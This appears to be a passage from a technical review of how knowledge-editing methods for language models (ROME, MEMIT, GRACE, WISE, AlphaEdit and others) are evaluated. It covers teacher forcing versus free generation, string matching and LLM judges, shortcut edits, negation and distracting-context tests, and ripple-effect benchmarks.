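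The prompt instruction is a single line asking the model to answer the question, with the question and answer labelled "Q" and "A". Adding it, with everything else unchanged, lowers ROME's score from 0.985 to 0.930 and GRACE's from 0.998 to 0.412. Instructions like this usually help the unedited Llama 3, so the loss comes from the edits, which work best on the exact prompt used to make them.

When the model generates freely instead of being given the answer tokens, ROME loses only 1.8 points with the bare question, and FT-M loses nothing. With the instruction, ROME loses 7.9 points, FT-M 13.7 and WISE 24.6. An early mistake does more damage in free generation because the model has to continue from it.

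Scoring answers with a judge instead of by the share of matching tokens lowers ROME's score on the bare question by another 1.3 points. ROME scores 0.903 if the output has to match the target exactly. WISE, which gets more answers partly right, falls from 0.765 to 0.700 with the judge and to 0.646 with exact matching.

For ROME, the choice of where the answer ends matters most. When the model is given the bare question and the judge scores its answer, ROME's score falls from 0.954 to 0.478 if the answer may run on to a natural stopping point. FT-M falls from a perfect score to 0.202. Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most severe flaw in the usual test because it reveals both the content and the length of the answer. On these figures, revealing the length inflates ROME's score more than revealing the content does.

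The edited models often give the right answer but repeat it or add irrelevant or false text. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another correctly named Mary Kom as a nominated member of India's upper house, but the full sentence was about boxing at the Olympics. A third answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

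These failures are not equally serious. Under the judge's instructions, a repeated answer counts as wrong, so the Röntgen answer fails even though every name in it is correct. That rule is reasonable for a model that people will use, but too strict for testing only whether the edit changed the fact. Yang and colleagues give examples of the different failures but don't count them, so it is unclear how much of the fall comes from false statements and how much from failing to stop.

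The effects also depend on one another, so there is no single number for how much each choice inflates the results. The instruction lowers scores when the tester cuts the output at the target's length, but when the output can run longer, it raises ROME's score from 0.478 to 0.556 and FT-M's from 0.202 to 0.528. Yang and colleagues attribute these gains to the model stopping more reliably.

### Why editors with added memory fall furthest

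GRACE and WISE, the two added-memory editors, have some of the best scores under the usual test and the worst under WILD. On QAEdit, GRACE scores at least 0.983 on every model under the usual test and at most 0.018 under WILD. WISE's score falls from 0.998 to 0.216 on Llama-2-7b-chat and from 0.979 to 0.024 on Mistral-7b.

Yang and colleagues say scores fall mainly because the edited models add false information after the correct answer. That fits WISE, which drops from 0.700 to 0.046 on the bare question when the output may continue past the target's length. It explains only part of GRACE's fall. With the instruction, GRACE scores 0.003 even when the tester cuts the output at the target's length, so longer output can barely lower its score.

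The rest probably comes from the radius around each of GRACE's stored edits. An added instruction can move the prompt's internal state outside that radius, so the original model produces the answer. QAEdit keeps only questions the original model got wrong, so this answer is almost certain to be wrong again.

*CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in models that take images as input. On Qwen2.5-VL, GRACE succeeded on 91.2% of the original questions, but on only 0.2% of reworded questions and 0.3% of questions with a different photograph of the same subject.

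### How far the result extends

Yang and colleagues present their work as proof that the problem exists and did not try to test every editor or model. Their largest model has 8 billion parameters, and the step-by-step comparison covers only one model and one dataset, although they report that the findings hold for others. They also left out editors that put facts in the prompt, though they say these may do better on question answering.

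Newer editors still score lower with free generation than with supplied tokens. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, scored several editors both ways after applying 743 zsRE edits in sequence to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. AlphaEdit scored 0.882 with supplied tokens and 0.538 with free generation. The paper's own method, GLIME, scored 0.915 and 0.670.

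Free generation does not always give the lower score. In the same study, a stabilised version of ROME scored 0.026 with supplied answer tokens and 0.074 with free generation on MQuAKE, a benchmark of facts and their consequences. Both scores are very low, but their order shows that the two tests measure different things. A model can miss the first expected token and still write the answer a few words later.

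Some papers use free generation but keep other parts of the usual test. *HoReN* (2026) lets the model write its own tokens but stops it at the target's length and scores the share that match the target, position by position. The model is no longer given the answer, but the test still misses anything it would have written past that length. Matching by position can also be very harsh. If the target is "Rio de Janeiro" and the model starts with "the Rio de", no token is in the right place and the score is zero.

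### Searching the output for the answer

When a model generates text freely, an evaluator has to decide whether the text contains the right answer. The simplest way is to search for the target string, as MQuAKE and RippleEdits do. This search takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it doesn't account for what the text says about the target.

Pohl and colleagues tested this method by having edited models generate 64 tokens per question and marking 200 examples by hand. They chose 150 in which at least one editor's output first matched the target in its second half. In the other 50, every editor's output was either correct at once or never correct. The raters judged only whether the first answer in the text was correct.

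Some matches were accidental. For a prompt about where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, the model's answer was the Italian Parliament, but the search found the target, "Rome", in a later sentence about where he was born. In another case, the correct answer was "lithium" and the model's output began with "Lithium". The case-sensitive search missed that word but found "lithium" in a later phrase about salts, so the answer was marked correct only because of the later mention.

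Very short targets cause similar trouble. Pohl and colleagues gave their raters an example that asks whether Julius Hoffman is still alive, with "no" as the expected answer. They count the model's response, which said Hoffman had been found dead, as correct. A plain search for "no" would find it in that response only inside the word "not".

The search missed few correct answers as long as the model wrote at least 10 tokens, but false matches became more common once the output passed 30. The choice of length therefore has to balance missed answers against false matches, and it can also favour some editors over others. With longer outputs, an editor that retrieved the four most relevant edits seemed to improve relative to one that put all the edits in the prompt, but the hand marking suggested that much of this gain came from more false matches.

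Other papers have changed the rule to reduce such errors. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) limits the output to the token length of the old or new answer, whichever is longer, then searches it for both, ignoring capitals. The short limit makes accidental matches unlikely, but a model that starts with "the city of" may reach it before naming the city. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) allows 50 tokens and requires the new answer to appear and the old one to be absent. This catches a model that gives both cities as the answer, but it also fails "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome, not Paris".

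### Asking another model to mark the answers

An LLM judge is a second language model that marks answers right or wrong. It can accept different wording and ignore an accidental mention, but the quality of the marking depends on the judge. Pohl and colleagues compared two LLM judges and string matching with human raters, using the first 24 tokens of each answer. The figures are the share of each method's marks that agreed with the raters.

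| Dataset | String matching | Qwen2.5-32B as judge | Mistral-7B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 0.882 | 0.903 | 0.625 |
| CounterFact | 0.917 | 0.955 | 0.647 |
| MQuAKE | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.654 |
| RippleEdits | 0.896 | 0.903 | 0.757 |

The larger judge was slightly better than string matching, and the smaller one was much worse. The comparison probably favors string matching, because the late matches that define most of the sample come after the first 24 tokens. Most of the sample is unusual cases, so these error rates are not typical of the two judges or string matching.

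Editing benchmarks are particularly hard for judges because many of the answers counted as correct are false. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers in four question-answering datasets with wrong ones and wrote candidate answers that matched them. A judge that follows its instructions should accept these candidates. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o accepted 71.2% of them when the wrong answer was plausible and 26.8% when it was a random answer of the same type, such as a different person's name.

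In one example, the reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The candidate answer matched the reference, but the judge marked it wrong because the right answer was Shere Khan. Instructing GPT-4o to rely only on the reference helped but did not solve the problem. The newer GPT-5 accepted about 99% of the matching answers with either kind of replacement.

Lee and colleagues also found that judges had more trouble with stable facts than with ones that change quickly. An edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome is therefore more likely to confuse a judge than one that changes who is prime minister. Pohl and colleagues tried to avoid this by telling their judges to imagine that the new answer was true.

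This could affect Yang and colleagues' results, since they used GPT-4o-mini to grade answers on CounterFact, where the target answers are false. Lee and colleagues did not test that model, but in Yang and colleagues' results FT-M scored 0.916 on CounterFact with Llama 3, which would be very unlikely if the judge often rejected false targets. The headline figure of 38.5% is even less likely to be affected, because the targets in QAEdit are true.

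Judges can also be too lenient. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that they are often better at recognising correct answers than at spotting wrong ones. A judge may therefore pass a plausible wrong answer as well as fail an unusual correct one, and these errors don't necessarily cancel out.

Long outputs add to the difficulty. Gu and colleagues point out that most editing targets have fewer than five tokens, while the judge may have to read up to 512. They scored three recent editors, AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit, in three ways after sequential edits to Llama 3.

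| Editor | Supplied tokens (%) | Free generation, exact match (%) | Free generation, LLM judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 |

AlphaEdit and the unedited model score higher with an LLM judge than with exact matching, as we would usually expect, because a judge can accept synonyms that exact matching rejects. But RLEdit scores 13.6 points lower with the judge, possibly because the judge penalised text after the answer. Gu and colleagues used the judging instructions from Yang and colleagues, which treat repetition as an error. A paper that reports an LLM judge's score should therefore also state which model was the judge, what its instructions were and how much text it received.

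### Models that reason before they answer

Some recent models write out their reasoning before answering. Teacher forcing skips that step, because the tester puts the answer tokens straight after the question. An edit can therefore pass the test even if the model would give a different answer after reasoning.

Huang and colleagues show this with a photograph of the central library of UNAM, a university in Mexico City. The edit was meant to make the model identify the institution as Brasenose College, Oxford. With the answer tokens supplied, the model predicted the new name almost perfectly. When it generated freely, it produced reasoning that identified the building as UNAM's, pointed out the conflict with the edit and rejected the edit.

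To detect such cases, they define a stricter measure, Grounded Success. The answer must match the edit target, and an LLM judge must confirm that the written reasoning bases the answer on the edited fact. They compare this measure with teacher forcing for six editors, using 200 test items. On Vision-R1, a reasoning model, the gap between the two scores ranged from 5.5 to 99 percentage points and was largest for WISE on images that contradicted the edit. On LLaVA-1.5, which answers without written reasoning, the gaps were below 23 points.

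The failures had different causes. After editing with fine-tuning, LoRA or WISE, none of Vision-R1's outputs kept the format that separates its reasoning from its answer. WISE also produced loops or garbled text in 68% of cases. IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt, kept the format in 85.5% of outputs, but those outputs often contained arguments against the edit. With a new photograph of the subject, IKE's Grounded Success was 57.2% when the image was compatible with the edit and 10.8% when it was not. On LLaVA-1.5, the figures were 99.7% and 92.3%.

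Part of the gap comes from the definition of success. A model that gives the new answer without referring to the edited fact in its reasoning scores zero, although a user would see the right answer. The definition also suits CRANE, the editor that Huang and colleagues propose, which retrieves the relevant edit and gives it to a model trained with rewards for citing edits in its reasoning. CRANE reached 96.9% on conflicting images, but a fairer comparison would also report how often each editor produced the right answer, regardless of its reasoning.

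The tests used models with about 7 billion parameters, and the hardest edits contradicted something visible in a photograph. An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome might work more easily on a text-only reasoning model, which would have no picture of Paris to contradict it. But the model could still reason from everything else it had learned about the tower, most of which the edit would leave unchanged.

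## Testing other wordings, contexts and negated questions

An edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome should hold however someone phrases the question. To measure this paraphrase generalization, researchers typically apply the formula for efficacy to reworded prompts. On CounterFact, an edit with rewordings $p'_1, \dots, p'_m$ gets the **paraphrase score**

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[\,P(o_{\text{new}} \mid p'_j) > P(o_{\text{old}} \mid p'_j)\right].$$

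If the edited model gives Rome a higher probability than Paris on one of two rewordings, the score is 0.5. On zsRE and QAEdit, the usual score is top-token accuracy on the reworded question.

### Three ways to reword a prompt

zsRE's machine-translated rewordings often change little. In an example from Gu and colleagues, "Which fictional universe does Super-man belong to?" becomes "In which fictional universe does Super-man exist?" For QAEdit, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite each question, so that "To whom was Grete Stern married?" becomes "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?"

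CounterFact tests whether an edit still works when the prompt expresses the relation in other words, usually after some unrelated text. For the tower, such a prompt might read "The album sold badly in Canada. The Eiffel Tower can be found in".

These differences make paraphrase scores hard to compare across datasets. Yang and colleagues tested 17 combinations of editor and model on zsRE, QAEdit and CounterFact. With supplied answer tokens, the average paraphrase score was 0.79 on zsRE, 0.78 on QAEdit and only 0.41 on CounterFact, although success on the edited prompts was about 0.96 on each.

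CounterFact's harder prompts probably explain only part of this gap. Gu and colleagues report that an unedited Llama 3 already scores 45% on zsRE's rewordings when the tester supplies the answer tokens, which means that much of the zsRE score may not come from the edit. When Yang and colleagues let the models write their own answers and used an LLM to grade them, the averages were much closer: 0.40 on zsRE, 0.35 on QAEdit and 0.28 on CounterFact.

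The scoring rule can matter even more than the prompts. In that study, which counted an answer only if it was the model's top choice, ROME scored 0.45 on CounterFact's rewordings with Llama-2-7b-chat. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) instead compared the likelihoods of the old and new answers, using edits from CounterFact and RippleEdits. ROME scored 93.6% on rewordings there with Llama-2-7B.

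### An edit that responds to the name alone

Every rewording of an edited prompt contains the subject's name, and the right answer is always the new object. A model that produces "Rome" whenever it reads "Eiffel Tower" would therefore get a perfect paraphrase score without having learned anything about location.

| Prompt | Model that has learned the new location | Model that responds only to the name |
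|---|---|---|
| Which city do I visit to see the Eiffel Tower? | Rome | Rome |
| The Louvre is in | Paris | Paris |
| The Eiffel Tower was completed in | 1889 | Rome |
| The Eiffel Tower is not in | Paris, or another city | Rome |
| True or false: the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. | True | Unpredictable |

Both models pass the tests in the first two rows, which correspond to CounterFact's tests of rewordings and neighbouring subjects. The models' results differ only in the other three rows.

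Editors such as ROME and MEMIT are especially likely to create this shortcut. They change a layer's output at the last token of the subject's name, and a language model's internal state at any token depends only on the text up to and including that token. "The Eiffel Tower is in", "The Eiffel Tower is not in" and "The Eiffel Tower was completed in" are identical up to "Tower", so the edit has the same effect there in all three. The model can only distinguish them later, when it combines that state with the words that follow.

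The edit request doesn't rule out the shortcut either. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that many models can fit the same request perfectly, because it specifies the answer to only one prompt. Which of these models an editor produces depends on details such as the layer it changes and how it searches for the new values.

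### Other questions about the same subject

Zhang and colleagues built the EVOKE benchmark to detect such shortcuts. It has 1,489 false edits, and most of its test prompts mention the edited subject or relation but have a correct answer other than the new object. For example, one edit changes the origin of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia. A prompt about his profession then tests whether the model links his name to "Philadelphia", and a prompt about Max Mosley's origin tests whether it links the relation to "Philadelphia".

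On these prompts, an edited model passes if the correct answer is more probable than the new object:

$$P(o_{\text{correct}} \mid p) > P(o_{\text{new}} \mid p).$$

The *editing overfit score* is the percentage of passes, so higher is better, despite the name. The table gives results for GPT-J. Its last three columns are overfit scores, and the final one uses prompts such as "Spike Hughes originates from Philadelphia. Max Mosley originates from".

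| Editor | Paraphrase score | Same subject, other relation | Other subject, same relation | New fact stated before the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 80.4 | 84.3 | 64.8 |
| ROME | 99.3 | 6.8 | 79.6 | 32.6 |
| MEMIT | 95.2 | 17.7 | 82.1 | 39.3 |
| MEND | 54.2 | 33.8 | 53.1 | 29.4 |
| ROME with LTI | 96.3 | 28.4 | 81.9 | 49.7 |
| MEMIT with LTI | 91.0 | 29.9 | 82.8 | 48.6 |

ROME has the best paraphrase score and the worst score on other questions about the same subject. On those questions, the new object's average probability rose from 0.6% to 54%, so the poor score reflects more than a slight change in ranking. Scores on questions about other subjects barely fell, which is consistent with the edit linking the subject's name to the new answer. MEND did badly on both kinds of question.

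The last column also shows that the problem can occur without weight editing. Stating the new fact in the prompt cut the unedited model's score on questions about other people from 84.3 to 64.8. The loss is larger in the edited models, but they have the new fact in both their weights and the prompt.

Improving the paraphrase score can strengthen the shortcut. When Zhang and colleagues trained MEMIT's edits on several rewordings of each fact, the paraphrase score rose and all four overfit scores fell, including the one for multi-step questions. Training on other facts about the same subject raised all four, because it gave the editor examples in which the subject's name should lead to a different answer.

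Their own repair, Learn the Inference (LTI), takes its target from an unedited model that has the new fact in its prompt, introduced by "Imagine that". The editor then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{subject}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}.$$

LTI's first term penalises differences from a reference model's internal state at the subject's last token, the second penalises differences from its predictions, and the third makes the new answer likely. LTI raised ROME's same-subject score from 6.8 to 28.4, compared with 80.4 for the unedited model, and lowered ROME's score on rewordings by only 3 points.

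Changing MEMIT's search settings is a simpler repair and may work better. MEMIT searches for its new internal state in large steps, which tends to produce vectors far outside the model's normal range. Ye and colleagues cut the step size from 0.5 to 0.01 and allowed up to 100 steps instead of 25. On Llama 3.1, this version beat MEMIT with LTI on every EVOKE measure they compared. At least some of the shortcut therefore comes from an inherited setting, not from weight editing itself.

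Newer models show the same problem with the usual setting. After MEMIT edits, the new object scored higher than the correct answer on 70% to 75% of same-subject prompts in Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 2% to 6% before editing. Paraphrase scores were all above 95%.

### Adding "not" to the prompt

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that shortcuts undermine the whole locate-then-edit approach. It compares the approach to an adversarial attack that adds a little meaningless noise to a picture of a panda so that an image classifier labels it a gibbon. Both methods search for a small change that produces a chosen output, and neither has to take the input's meaning into account.

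Their main test uses negation. For example, one CounterFact edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They made each edit in a positive ("is English") or negative ("is not English") form, then tested it with a prompt ending in "is" or "is not". They tested nine locate-then-edit methods on Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), with 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. The table shows how often Llama 3 gave the edit's target, such as "English", after MEMIT edits.

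| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

Liu and colleagues define *rectified efficacy* as the score for a matched pair minus the score for a mismatched one. On CounterFact, MEMIT scores 98.2 before the subtraction and 69.4 on negated prompts, so its rectified efficacy is 28.8.

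They conclude that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets, but their own figures for Wiki-Counterfact don't support this. On that dataset, Llama 3 gave the new answer after "is not" in only 4% to 8% of cases, depending on the editor, and Qwen2.5 in 2% to 15%, so the word "not" clearly made a difference. The likelihood comparison looks worse, because the new answer was still more likely than the old one on 76% to 81% of Llama 3's negated prompts. A model that has accepted the edit should favour the old answer after "is not", although both answers may be improbable.

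The high scores on the other datasets are hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues do not report how often an unedited model completes "The Eiffel Tower is not in" with "Paris". If it often does, an edited model that writes "Rome" is treating the new fact much as it treats its other knowledge. Unedited models do have trouble with negation. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that wrongly flag negated statements as hallucinations, and editing 1,000 negated facts into them with AlphaEdit did not solve the problem.

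The results also lack a comparison with a model given the new fact in its prompt. A model told that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome might still continue "The Eiffel Tower is not in" with "Rome". If so, the problem would be how the model handles "not", and changing the editing method might not fix it.

In a second test in the same paper, Liu and colleagues avoided some of these problems by asking the edited models whether the new fact was true or false. A link from "Danielle Darrieux" to "English" would not produce the word "True", so a correct answer is better evidence that the edit changed more than one response. They excluded cases where the model answered "True" both before and after the edit, so every success is a change from "False" to "True".

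On CounterFact, Llama 3 accepted 64.6% of MEMIT's edits and 76.5% of AlphaEdit's, while Qwen2.5 accepted only 37.3% and 31.2%. The Llama 3 results are hard to explain if the edits work only through a shortcut to the target word, but the test doesn't check whether editing made the model more likely to answer "True" in general. Asking whether Darrieux's mother tongue is German would test for this.

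LTI, the repair that helped on EVOKE, makes little difference here. With LTI, MEMIT's score on negated CounterFact prompts fell only from 69.4 to 66.9 on Llama 3, and its score on the true-or-false test fell from 64.6 to 54.4. Reducing one kind of shortcut doesn't guarantee better results on another.

### Distracting sentences before the prompt

Edits can also fail because the model returns to its old answer. Park, Choi and colleagues built the CHED dataset to test this in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*. For 21,782 CounterFact edits, they used Wikidata, an online database of facts, to find words connected to the subject, the old answer or the new answer. They favoured rare, closely related words and had GPT-4o mini write a short sentence around each.

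For example, if an edit makes Michael Jordan a soccer player, the prompt comes after a sentence about FIBA, basketball's governing body. Under the paper's strict rule, an answer with "soccer" fails if it also contains "basketball". The table gives success rates on Llama 3 after 1,000 edits. CoRE is the paper's own editor, and EMMET is a relative of MEMIT.

| Sentence before the prompt | Unedited | MEMIT | CoRE | EMMET |
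|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 90.9 | 92.4 | 94.2 |
| Related to the subject (Magic Johnson) | 0.9 | 82.2 | 89.0 | 92.5 |
| Related to the old answer (FIBA) | 0.9 | 72.7 | 83.1 | 90.5 |
| Names the old answer (basketball) | 0.4 | 46.4 | 55.4 | 78.0 |
| Names the new answer (soccer) | 40.1 | 93.6 | 95.1 | 95.3 |

A sentence that never mentions basketball can lower MEMIT's score by 18 points. The larger drop when the sentence names basketball may be partly due to the scoring rule, because the model may just be repeating the word. A sentence that names soccer raises the score, and even an unedited model then succeeds 40% of the time.

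MEMIT's score depends on what the preceding text says and who appears to have written it. In a separate test with only 10 tokens of output, MEMIT scored 92.4% after random sentences and 86.5% after sentences related to the old answer. When the related sentences came from the user in a chat, the score fell to 73.9%. People often mention related things before asking a question, so a test without context probably overstates how well an edit will work in conversation.

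CoRE reduces the loss by editing with varied text before the prompt, including the subject and both answers. It also penalises differences between the internal states that these contexts produce:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefix}} = \frac{\lambda}{LD}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i<j}\left\|h_i^{\ell} - h_j^{\ell}\right\|^2.$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the state at layer $\ell$ with context $i$, $L$ is the number of layers included, and $D$ is the length of each state vector. The penalty discourages edits that depend on one context.

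However, CHED does not test for the shortcut from name to answer. Its prompts always contain the subject and always require the new object, so a model that responds only to the name would score very well. Robustness to context is therefore a good sign only if the model still gives other answers when it should. EMMET, for example, had the highest scores on distracting contexts, but the edited model averaged 7.4 on five general tests of ability, against 49.9 for the unedited model.

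Park and colleagues also tested the prompt-based editor IKE and reported success rates of 0% to 1%. Their strict scoring rule may explain some of these failures, so a failure does not necessarily mean that the new fact had no effect on the model's answer.

### Choosing between the old answer and the new one

Gu and colleagues asked edited models to choose between the old and new answers in a multiple-choice question, sometimes with "uncertain" as a third option. They call it **surface compliance** when a model gives the new answer in free text but does not choose it from the list. They tested three editors on 1,000 zsRE questions, mainly with Llama 3. The test also included short passages supporting one answer or another, so edits can be compared directly with facts placed in the prompt.

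| Passage before the question | Unedited | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 79.4 | 41.9 | 37.3 |
| Supports the new answer | 88.5 | 93.5 | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| Supports the old answer | 14.0 | 5.9 | 15.9 | 14.5 |
| Supports a third answer | 31.5 | 53.6 | 36.6 | 30.1 |

The numbers are the percentage of questions on which the model chose the new answer. Without a passage, AlphaEdit scores 79.4%, close to its 78.0% in free generation, so most of its edits seem to carry over. RLEdit falls from 72.5% to 41.9%, and UltraEdit from 58.5% to 37.3%. Surface compliance is therefore a serious problem for two of the three editors, but the results don't show that it affects weight editing in general.

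An unedited model scored 88.5% when given a supporting passage in its prompt, higher than all three editors. However, the passages contain about 60 words of supporting detail, far more than the single prompt and answer in an edit request.

Gu and colleagues interpret the failures as evidence that the old belief remains inside the model, but multiple-choice questions also measure only the model's output. Listing the old answer among the options could distract the model, much as naming it before the prompt does in CHED. Similarly, AlphaEdit's fall to 5.9% when given a passage supporting the old answer shows that one passage can override an edit, but the unedited model also follows such passages, and users often want a model to rely on text they provide.

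Editing the same fact repeatedly caused further problems. Gu and colleagues edited in the true answers, replaced them with false ones and then restored the true ones. AlphaEdit scored 79.4% after the first round and 56.8% after the third, although both rounds used the same facts. A test that edits each fact only once would miss this loss, which matters for facts that change often, such as who holds an office.

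### How far the shortcut explanation goes

There is strong evidence that ROME and MEMIT link the subject's name to the new answer. EVOKE shows this on models from 2019 to 2026, and how these editors work gives a clear reason for it. The evidence that edits carry no meaning at all is much weaker, because Llama 3 accepted most of the edited CounterFact statements as true under eight of the nine editors, and AlphaEdit did well on multiple choice.

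The tests also cover a limited range of editors and models. Liu and colleagues tested only locate-then-edit methods, and Gu and colleagues left out editors with added memory. EVOKE includes fine-tuning and MEND, whose edits often spread to other subjects. None of the models in these studies has more than 9 billion parameters.

Ye and colleagues, three of whom helped create EVOKE, defend weight editing. They argue that the usual tests require an immediate answer and so prevent models from combining facts as they would in a chat. When they asked edited chat models EVOKE's multi-step questions, the models often used the new fact correctly. Qwen3.5-9B scored 6.4 out of 100 on this measure before editing and 65.8 after editing with ROME, even though the new object beat the correct answer on 67% of same-subject prompts.

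This shows that an edit can be useful despite the shortcut, but the shortcut may still be there. In 81% of the correct answers, the model wrote out the intermediate fact first. Even a crude link from "Spike Hughes" to "Philadelphia" could supply that step, and the model could then answer from what it already knew about Philadelphia. A harder test would ask the same chat models about Hughes's profession, where the link gives the wrong answer. Ye and colleagues scored those questions only by comparing probabilities, so their results don't show how often a chat user would see the mistake.

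## Testing what should follow from the new fact

If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is also in Italy, and the mayor of its city is the mayor of Rome. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2024) treats a model's knowledge as a network of facts, each linking a subject to an object through a relation. An edit's ripple effects are all the further facts that the model must add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. Moving Rome from Italy to France would affect many facts, including which country the Colosseum is in and what language people speak in the city. Giving the musician Prince a new sibling would affect far fewer.

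### The six criteria in RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues' benchmark, RippleEdits, has 4,000 edits (the paper's abstract gives 5,000). Half are true facts that had recently entered Wikidata. The other half are false, with 1,000 about subjects of widely varying popularity and 1,000 about subjects of heavily read Wikipedia pages. A program used handwritten rules and templates to generate test questions from Wikidata, with 19 to 27 per edit on average. The questions fall under six criteria, shown here for an edit that gives Prince a sibling named Nicholas Carminowe.

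| Criterion | Question after the edit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
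| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Same answer as before |

Logical generalization relies on rules about relations. For example, being a sibling works in both directions, and anything located in a city is also in that city's country. Both compositionality criteria combine the edited fact with another fact. The edited fact is the first step in compositionality I and the second in compositionality II, so compositionality II questions don't name Prince. Preservation and relation specificity test whether the edit has changed too much.

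A model can fail these questions because it lacks the other facts they depend on. Cohen and colleagues therefore keep a question only if the model gave those facts correctly before the edit. For example, if an edit gives someone a new mother, they check that the model can name her children before asking about the person's new siblings. They also drop every edit that failed on the edited prompt itself.

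This filter removed most of the questions about recent facts, leaving 33% for GPT-J and 44% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, compared with 76% and 87% on the popular subjects. The scores therefore describe only the consequences of successful edits, among facts the model already knew. Since the filter depends on both the model and the editing method, two methods may also be tested on different questions.

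### RippleEdits scores by editor and criterion

In the table's in-prompt baseline, the new fact comes before the question, in a sentence that begins "Imagine that". The models generated up to 20 tokens, and Cohen and colleagues marked the output by string matching, accepting aliases. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on popular subjects.

| Model | Editor | Logical | Comp. I | Comp. II | Specificity | Aliasing | Preservation | Average |
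|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MEND | 25.9 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 21.2 | 100 | 100 | 43.9 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 5.5 | 44.1 | 21.0 | 22.3 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 48.4 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 7.0 | 45.9 | 23.7 | 24.8 | 100 | 100 | 50.2 |
| LLaMA | ROME | 22.0 | 37.4 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 100 | 100 | 49.4 |
| LLaMA | In-prompt | 57.2 | 85.1 | 67.6 | 78.0 | 100 | 100 | 81.3 |
| GPT-3 | In-prompt | 31.0 | 86.1 | 65.6 | 83.8 | 100 | 100 | 77.7 |

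The averages make the weight editors look better than they are, because every method did almost perfectly on aliasing and preservation. Without those two columns, ROME averages 24% on LLaMA and the in-prompt baseline 72%. (Under free generation, Pohl and colleagues found that even an unedited model outscored most editors on RippleEdits.)

The results also depend heavily on which facts the tester edits. For popular subjects, ROME on GPT-J scored 5.5% on logical generalization and 99.0% on preservation, compared with 53.8% and 15.2% for the randomly chosen ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that logical generalization is harder for popular subjects because more facts depend on them.

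No weight editor scored best on every test. Averaged over all three groups of facts on GPT-2 XL, MEND scored highest on logical generalization, at 39.1% against 26.5% for ROME and 29.0% for MEMIT. But it scored 17.0% and 13.6% on the two kinds of composition, where the others scored between 35% and 39%.

Cohen and colleagues also sorted 200 failures for each method by hand. On LLaMA, 71% of the in-prompt baseline's failures were answers such as "unknown" or "a mystery", compared with 45% for ROME. ROME more often produced a wrong name or unrelated text (34.5% against 18%) or the old answer (20.5% against 11%). For most users, an answer of "unknown" does less harm than a wrong name, but the accuracy score counts both as failures.

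### Longer chains in MQuAKE

*MQuAKE* (2023) introduced a benchmark of questions that require chaining two to four facts. To build each question, a program starts from a subject in Wikidata and follows relations from fact to fact, for example from the Eiffel Tower to its city, to the city's country, and to the country's head of government. The program then changes one or more facts in the chain and follows the altered chain to a new answer. GPT-3.5 writes three versions of each question, mentioning only the starting subject and the relations.

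Most researchers use a set of 3,000 cases with edits that introduce false facts, with 1,000 cases for each chain length. Almost two thirds of these cases change more than one fact. Another set, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 cases, each with one edit based on a real change in the world.

The benchmark has separate scores for the edit and for the chain:

- **Edit-wise success** is the share of edited facts that the model gives when asked about them directly.
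- **Instance-wise accuracy** is the share of cases in which the model gives every fact in the chain correctly, one question at a time.
- **Multi-hop accuracy** is the share of cases in which the model answers the whole question correctly in at least one of its three versions.

Editing methods often do well on direct questions about the new fact but very badly on multi-step questions that depend on it. The original version of *MQuAKE* reports that GPT-J answered 43.4% of the multi-step questions correctly before editing but only 7.6% after ROME edits. Correcting the data changed these figures only slightly, to 40.5% and 7.4%.

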